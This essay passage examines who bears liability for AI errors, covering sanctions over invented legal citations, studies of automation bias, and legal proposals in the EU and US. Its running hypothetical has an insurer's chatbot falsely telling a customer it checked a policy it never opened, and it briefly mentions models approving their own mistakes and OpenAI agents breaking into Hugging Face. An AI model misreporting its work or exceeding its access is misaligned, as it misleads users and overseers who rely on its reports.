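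The largest penalty against American lawyers for AI errors is about $110,000, in a family dispute over an Oregon winery. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* describes three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. After the other side pointed out the errors, the lawyer Stephen Brigandi removed them and filed the argument again. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and permanently dismissed the client's $12 million lawsuit.

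Clarke thought the client herself might have used the AI. Brigandi never said otherwise, but as her lawyer he was responsible for the briefs no matter who wrote them.

The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal. To find that error, someone would have had to compare the brief with the trial record, because checking that every cited case exists would not reveal invented testimony.

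### Doctors and patient messages

Under California's AB 3030 law, in force since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must label the message and explain how to reach a human. They can leave out the label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is much like the one for human editors in the EU's AI Act.

An experiment published in 2025 by Joshua Biro and colleagues suggests that this review may miss most errors. Twenty primary-care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Under the California rule, a clinic could send such messages without a label because a doctor had read them.

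### How often people follow wrong advice

Experts do better than beginners at spotting a model's mistakes, but not as much better as one might hope. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
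|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct, but more than doubled the success rate when they were wrong. Even the most experienced group, however, was wrong more often than right when given wrong suggestions. Starting with ten correct suggestions probably encouraged trust, as a good model does in ordinary use because most of its answers are right.

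In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed a business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong but a careful consultant could solve by comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. Newer models might solve the problem, but many of the consultants using GPT-4 failed to reject its wrong answer even though they had all the information they needed to do so.

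### What warnings and confidence labels change

The easiest remedy for a provider is to warn users that the model can be wrong. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested this and two other changes with 400 people, who answered logic or estimation questions alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a warning, some saw advice with the uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw advice that left them to work out the final answer. These changes made people rely less on wrong advice, but people also rejected more of the good advice, so they generally did not get better at choosing which advice to follow.

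A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer therefore does little to help people decide which answers to doubt.

Expressing doubt about a specific answer can help users judge it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with access to an AI search engine's answers. When the engine began with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

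But a label is only as reliable as the signal it is based on. A label based on Gemma's approval of its own quiz answers, for example, would reassure people that most of Gemma's wrong answers were right.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had some participants either decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got a suggestion with an explanation. But they least liked the designs that helped most, so a company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has a reason not to use them.

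### The cost of checking

Checking also takes time, and people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date.

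As models improve, users have to spend longer checking to find each error. Suppose a lawyer takes six minutes to look up a citation and read enough of the case to see whether it supports the argument. Finding an error takes an hour on average if one citation in ten is wrong, and ten hours if one in a hundred is wrong. The rarer errors do far less harm overall, but checking for them is more tedious, and a busy lawyer who has found nothing wrong all week may well stop checking.

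When users don't check a model's output, someone else often has to. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeal in which lawyers cited fake cases and the court had to verify every citation itself. The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay more than $30,000 of the other side's legal fees.

### Whether the user is the right person to check

There is a good case for leaving the final check to the user, because only the user knows what the output is for and can still decide not to send it. A provider can't tell whether a paragraph about a roofer's conviction is for a news report or a rival's campaign, and can't check a brief against a trial record it has never seen. If providers had to guarantee every answer for every purpose, they would probably refuse many useful requests.

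The opposing argument is that people often consult a model because they lack the knowledge to check it. The arthritis patient asked how often to take methotrexate because she didn't know. To verify the answer, she would have to ask a doctor or pharmacist, whose time she may have been trying to save. Google's argument that users could check its links failed in Munich partly for a similar reason.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the user has to check. Someone without a lawyer can search for a case by name in a free database, so it is reasonable to expect them to confirm that it exists. But they may be unable to tell whether it supports their argument, and no warning or signature will change that. Lawyers have the training, the databases and a strong personal reason to check, yet hundreds have filed invented cases. A duty to check is unlikely to work better for a patient with none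 of these advantages. For consumers, the contract clause probably does more to decide who bears the loss than to prevent it.

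## Proposals for dividing responsibility

The law could place each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, instead of letting contracts leave it with users. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed this test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), called that party the cheapest cost avoider.

### The cheapest way to prevent a mistake

Suppose a homeowner who is going away for 45 days asks their insurer's chatbot whether their policy will cover a burst pipe. The policy stops covering water damage once a home has been empty for 30 days, unless the customer pays $40 for an extension. The chatbot replies that cover lasts 60 days. When the customer asks whether it has checked, it replies that it has read the policy, although it never opened the file. The customer doesn't buy the extension, a pipe bursts on day 40, and the insurer refuses to pay for the $20,000 of damage.

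The insurer bought the chatbot from another company, the provider. Each party knows and controls different things:

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How often the model makes mistakes or falsely claims to have checked something | Training, testing and published limits |
| Insurer | Its own policies and earlier complaints | Which files the chatbot can open, and when a person takes over |
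| Customer | Their travel plans | Whether to read the policy or phone the insurer |

Suppose the chatbot answers 100,000 policy questions a year and gets 1% wrong, and one wrong answer in 50 leads to a $20,000 loss. Customers then lose $400,000 a year. Software that compared each answer with the customer's policy might cost the insurer $50,000 and prevent 90% of the losses, or $360,000. If every customer instead spent 20 minutes reading the policy, with their time valued at $15 an hour, the reading would cost $500,000 and might prevent half the losses. On these invented figures, the insurer is the cheapest avoider.

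The chatbot's false claim that it checked the policy is a separate mistake. The provider can test for this mistake once on behalf of every company that uses the chatbot, much as OpenAI tests whether its models misreport finished work. The insurer can also address it easily by letting the chatbot say "checked" only when the system's records show that the chatbot opened the policy.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that, as models improve, people will be able to tell AI-written text from human writing only if the generator supports detection, for example by adding a hidden watermark or keeping a log of everything it writes. They therefore place the duty on the organisations that build the generators, not on companies that build products on top of them.

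Under fault liability, a court has to compare the cost of a precaution with the losses from skipping it. The formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 treats a company as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the losses it would probably prevent. An insurer that saved $50,000 by exposing customers to $360,000 of losses would fail that test. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the losses whether or not it was careless, so it has its own reason to find the cheapest check, and the court doesn't need to know what the check costs.

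### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a legal duty on providers to reduce "careless speech", their term for subtle errors, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because experts may believe it too. Providers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and design them to reflect a representative range of sources.

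A duty of truth would be largely new. Wachter and colleagues found few such duties in EU law, and most of those apply to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The precedent they consider most promising is a 2013 German ruling against Google over defamatory autocomplete suggestions. It is much narrower than a duty of truth because it required Google to act only once it knew of an infringement.

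Wachter and colleagues also collected providers' warnings. In May 2024, Google recommended a double-check feature on its Gemini help page. It also warned that the feature could present a web page as supporting an answer when the page contradicted it, so users still had to check the results themselves.

One wrong answer probably wouldn't prove a breach, because the duty concerns how a provider designs its model. Someone would have to show that the provider had done too little to reduce careless speech, and a regulator with access to test results could do that much more easily than the insurer's customer. But a fine or an order to improve the model would not repay the customer's $20,000. The provider is also not the cheapest avoider of this mistake, since it can't align a model with a policy it has never seen.

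Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that regulators already rely too heavily on accuracy. People may trust a more accurate model so much that they stop checking it, and accuracy scores can miss flattery or a false impression of consensus. They call this the accuracy paradox.

Greater accuracy can increase the share of answers that mislead users if it leads them to stop checking, but this effect has a limit. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and half its users catch every mistake while the other half catch none, so 5% of its answers mislead someone. If accuracy rises to 94% and everyone stops checking, 6% of answers mislead someone. But at 99% accuracy, at most 1% can, however trusting the users are. The total harm could still grow if people then asked the chatbot far more questions.

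The objection about flattery and consensus is a good one against a rule that covers only factual errors. It is weaker against the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, which also covers bias and the range of sources. However, this wider scope makes the duty harder to enforce, because a court can check a date far more easily than it can decide whether an answer reflects a fair range of views.

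### The chatbot as the company's agent

*AI and Liability* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. An AI is the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, and the law should treat it that way. A company that would be liable for a human writer's false summary would also be liable for the same summary by an AI. The argument is mainly about incentives. If a company could use a faulty AI as an excuse, it could cut both its staff costs and its liability by replacing people with AI.

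The comparison with staff does not settle every case, because a company is bound only by what an employee had authority to say or reasonably appeared to have authority to say. A customer can reasonably assume that an insurer's chatbot has authority to explain a policy, but not to promise 100,000 yuan if it makes a mistake, as the chatbot in the Hangzhou case did.

The customer may also have to prove carelessness, an odd standard to apply to software. A court could instead ask whether a human clerk who gave the same answer would have been careless. A clerk who claimed to have read a policy without opening it would clearly have been careless.

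The main objection is that the rule could make useful services too expensive. Schneier estimates that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, and accepts that liability for them could devastate the feature. The estimate is too high, because it applies a 10% error rate to all Google searches and not every search produces an overview. Most of the errors are also harmless. The objection is weak for an insurer that explains its own policies, since the right answers are in its files. It is stronger for a small shop that can't test the model and whose contract limits what it can recover from the provider.

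### The European Union's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept fault liability under national law but helped claimants with the evidence in two ways:

- If a claim about a high-risk system was plausible, a court could order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.
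- If the claimant proved that the company was at fault and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the fault had led to the output. It had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.

For other systems, the second presumption applied only if the court thought the link was excessively difficult to prove. The company could rebut both presumptions.

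Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal could have covered purely financial losses where national law did. But its preamble said there was no need to cover damage caused by a person's own decision if the AI had only supplied information or advice. The insurer's customer read the chatbot's answer and then decided not to buy the extension, so the proposal would probably not have covered the loss. It also excluded claims for breach of contract. Reviving the 2022 text would therefore do little for most people misled by a chatbot.

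On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, saying that nobody would call the charger innovative and that its manufacturer would have to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

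Kokalari's reply does not answer the point about compensation, because authorities can fine a company under the AI Act without the injured person receiving anything. But the comparison with a phone charger is also incomplete, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger if it injures someone. The larger gaps concern financial losses and harm from systems that are not yet on the market.

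The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, names the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Parliament can ask for a new directive, but only the Commission can propose one, and Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, said repeatedly in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

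### Two American bills

In the United States, two Senate bills would move liability in opposite directions. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI under federal law and would cover financial harm. A claimant could win against a developer, which usually means the provider, by proving that one of these caused the harm:

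- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express warranty that the developer had made.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

In a claim about careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The insurer's customer could cite as an alternative a chatbot that outputs "checked" only after it has opened the policy.

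A deployer would be liable under the bill only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer couldn't be made to pay, for example because the developer was insolvent. This fits badly with the cheapest-avoider test. If the insurer had given the chatbot an outdated policy, the insurer could have prevented the mistake most easily, but the federal claim would be against the developer. The customer might still have a claim against the insurer under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. An insurer that designed its own chatbot on top of a general model would probably count as a developer.

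The bill would also void terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could threaten caps like OpenAI's. Supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* argue that product liability already covers products from car brakes to aspirin. The National Law Review questions the fairness of applying the bill to new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law.

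The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would instead protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before releasing the system. The model card describes the system's training data, tests and limits. The specification includes the hidden instructions that the system receives and any constitution used in training. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known ways the system fails.

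The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. It would lose its protection if a late update caused harm, or if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

The bill's definition of an error includes failing at a task that the product claims it can do. The immunity could therefore cover a false claim to have checked, unless the developer had been reckless or had knowingly misled people. The immunity would not affect the insurer's customer, because no professional was involved. If a licensed broker had asked the chatbot and passed on the answer, the customer might be able to sue only the broker.

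*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) emphasises that professionals would still have to verify outputs and take responsibility for their advice. But even experts often miss a model's mistakes. Publishing the model's weaknesses could help them decide what to check, though it wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

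Neither bill has made visible progress. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed that bill as introduced, and in April, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* showed no co-sponsors or further action. Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a newer House bill, the CLAIM Act by the Democrat Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against AI developers.

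### California's rule on autonomy

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under this rule, an airline would find it much harder to defend itself by treating its chatbot as a separate entity, which is how the tribunal in Moffatt understood Air Canada's argument.

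The rule does not create a new right to compensation. The insurer's customer would have to prove the same things as before, and the insurer could still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else had caused it. The insurer and the provider could still blame each other. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill behind the rule, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the state's labour federation as a supporter and the California Chamber of Commerce as an opponent.

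### Independent verifiers

Another Californian bill, SB 813, originally offered companies legal protection in return for certification. Under an early version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and certification would have brought civil immunity for harm they caused. Wrongly certifying an unsafe product would have been especially damaging, because the certificate would have blocked injured people's claims as well as failing to prevent the harm.

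The governor signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, and the office's summary does not mention immunity. The law takes effect on 1 January. The software trade group BSA notes that late amendments removed a proposed standards commission and clarified that no developer or deployer has to hire a verifier. BSA still considers a single-state framework premature.

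Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). California also passed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Investigations that need the provider's help are difficult to keep independent. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. Payment alone doesn't prove bias, since manufacturers routinely pay for safety inspections, but a company that controls the credits can influence how much an investigator can examine.

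The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but it is very hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people.

A verifier could measure how often the insurer's chatbot falsely claims to have read a policy, and a court might find that rate useful. But the verifier would be certifying the chatbot as a whole, not the answer this customer received.

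### Federal limits on state law

Congress could override some of these state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

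A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, create a federal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft had not become law by early December.

Much will depend on the exact wording of the House draft. It could affect the audits in Illinois, which apply to developers. California's rule on autonomy might survive because it concerns defences in lawsuits and also applies to companies that only use AI. A federal duty of care could make up for some of what the states lost, but only if injured people could sue when it was breached.

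### The insurer's chatbot under each scheme

In a claim for careless advice, the customer would have to show that a correct answer would have changed what happened. This is easy to show if they would have bought the $40 extension. Someone who would have gone away without it anyway did not lose the $20,000 because of the chatbot.

The table applies each scheme to the case as if it were in force where the customer lives:

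| Scheme | Who would pay | What the customer must prove | Effect of "I have checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth duty | The provider might pay a fine, but not necessarily compensation | Nothing, if a regulator brings the case | Evidence against the provider if such claims are often false |
| Agency rule | The insurer | That the insurer would be liable if a clerk had said the same | Evidence against the insurer |
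| AI Liability Directive | The insurer, under ordinary national law | Usually fault, reliance and loss, with little or no help from the directive | Evidence against the insurer |
| AI LEAD Act | The chatbot's developer | One of the four grounds, and that it caused the loss | Evidence of careless design, or possibly a broken warranty |
| RISE Act | The insurer, under existing law | Whatever existing law requires | No effect on the developer's immunity |
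| California's rule on autonomy | The insurer, the provider or both, under existing law | The same as before the rule | Evidence against the insurer |
| SB 813 | The insurer, under existing law | The same as before the law | None, unless a verifier had tested such claims |

### What a self-check should count for

None of these schemes makes a model's approval of its own answer a defence. An insurer might still argue that it took due care by having the model review every answer, but the strength of that argument should depend on test results. If the insurer had tested the review on its own policies and found that it caught 90% of wrong answers, the review would count as a real precaution. An untested review deserves no credit, since a model may approve most of its own mistakes, as Gemma did. Even a tested review might not be enough if comparing answers with the policy would have caught more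 mistakes at a similar cost.

That argument would not help a developer that sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. The AI LEAD Act would make the developer liable no matter how carefully it had checked the system, so a good self-check would help it only by preventing harm.

A chatbot can tell a customer "I have checked your policy" without having run a check. Like a "verified" label, that claim encourages people to rely on the answer, and here the insurer's own records would show that it was false. The false claim should therefore count against the company responsible for the chatbot.

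The sentence might even be an express warranty under the AI LEAD Act, which defines the term to include any material statement of fact about the product. But the developer must have made the warranty, and a court might decide, as the Hangzhou court did, that a chatbot can't make promises on a company's behalf. A developer that advertised "every answer checked against your policy" could not use that argument.

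Courts would need to assess a company's check separately from its assurance to users that an answer has been checked. Penalising a company for running an imperfect check would give it a reason to switch off a check that caught some errors, and it might put the word "checked" on every answer if displaying the word counted in its favour. An insurer that wanted credit for checking could show the customer the relevant clause, so that the customer could see, for example, that cover stopped after 30 days.
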